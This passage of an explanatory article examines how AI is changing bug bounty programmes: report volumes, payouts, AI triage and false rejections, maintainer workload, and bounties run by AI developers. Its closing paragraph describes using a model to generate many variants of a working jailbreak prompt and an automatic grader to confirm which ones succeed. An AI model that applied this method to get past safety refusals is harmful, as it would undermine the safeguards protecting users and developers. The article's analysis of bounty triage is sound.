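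Researchers seem to be changing what they look for. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties, and 72% said their fastest-growing category was business logic, such as a refund process that a customer can abuse. A model may not recognise such a flaw because the reason a refund needs approval isn't in the code. Sprague calls this evidence suggestive, and HackerOne has a commercial interest in the continued value of human hackers. But total payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, which would be surprising if AI were driving skilled people out.

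That money may be spread over more findings. Valid reports have nearly doubled since January 2025, so the average payment per valid report has probably fallen, although the payment and report figures cover different periods. Researchers who can use AI to produce more good reports may earn more in total, while those who can't may earn less.

AI can also help with triage. Ng reports that HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, handles 70% of its reports without human involvement and aims to reach 85% by the end of 2026. It received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. If 70% of those were handled without human involvement, staff would have about 1,830 left to read each month, fewer than the total of about 2,540 that arrived in December. HackerOne uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates, and Immunefi has a tool that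 can warn researchers about a duplicate before they submit it.

These figures measure how much work AI can take over, but not how well it does it. If HackenProof's system wrongly rejected 1% of the reports it handled, about 43 researchers a month would be affected. Oyama and colleagues point out that researchers who expect wrongful rejections have less reason to search. In their model, a filter beats any rule that deters everyone, provided it removes only worthless reports. Platforms could measure a filter's accuracy by slipping reports of known flaws into the queue, much as a developer can use planted flaws to test a search.

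Even with perfect triage, teams would still have to fix the flaws that reports reveal. About 70% of the security leaders in HackerOne's research said that confirmed findings reach them faster than their teams can deal with them. Pesoli and colleagues expect maintainers' time to be the main shortage, especially in open-source projects, where AI can increase the number of reports but not the number of people who approve and release fixes. The Internet Bug Bounty used to allocate four-fifths of its money to finding flaws, a split that looks poorly suited to a shortage of maintainers' time.

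### What has reached AI developers' bounties

All the closures and pauses described above concerned conventional software. Google's AI bounty stayed open in October, and it takes reports about open-source projects closely tied to Google's AI products.

AI developers' security bounties for their ordinary software show some of the same pressures. Anthropic's rules allow it to close theoretical reports written by AI and require researchers to validate every flaw and provide a working demonstration. These rules suggest that Anthropic has received such reports or expects to, but they don't show how many. Easier searching may also help explain why OpenAI's security bounty accepted more flaws in the year to March 2026 but paid less per flaw on average.

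On HackerOne, valid reports of AI flaws rose by 222%, while the number of programmes covering AI systems doubled in two years. If both figures cover the same period, the average programme now receives about 60% more of these reports. The reports may include ordinary software bugs in AI products as well as flaws in a model's behaviour.

There is no public evidence of a similar flood of jailbreak reports. The biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic accept only approved researchers, which should keep out most spam. Getting approved also takes effort that attackers don't have to make, so these bounties may lose some capable people in the way Oyama and colleagues describe.

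Checking whether a jailbreak works can also be quicker than checking a software flaw, because a model can grade the answers. But AI could make it much harder to tell new jailbreaks from rewordings of old ones. Someone with one successful prompt could ask a model for a thousand variants, and an automatic grader might confirm that hundreds of them work. A reviewer would still have to decide how many different techniques they use.
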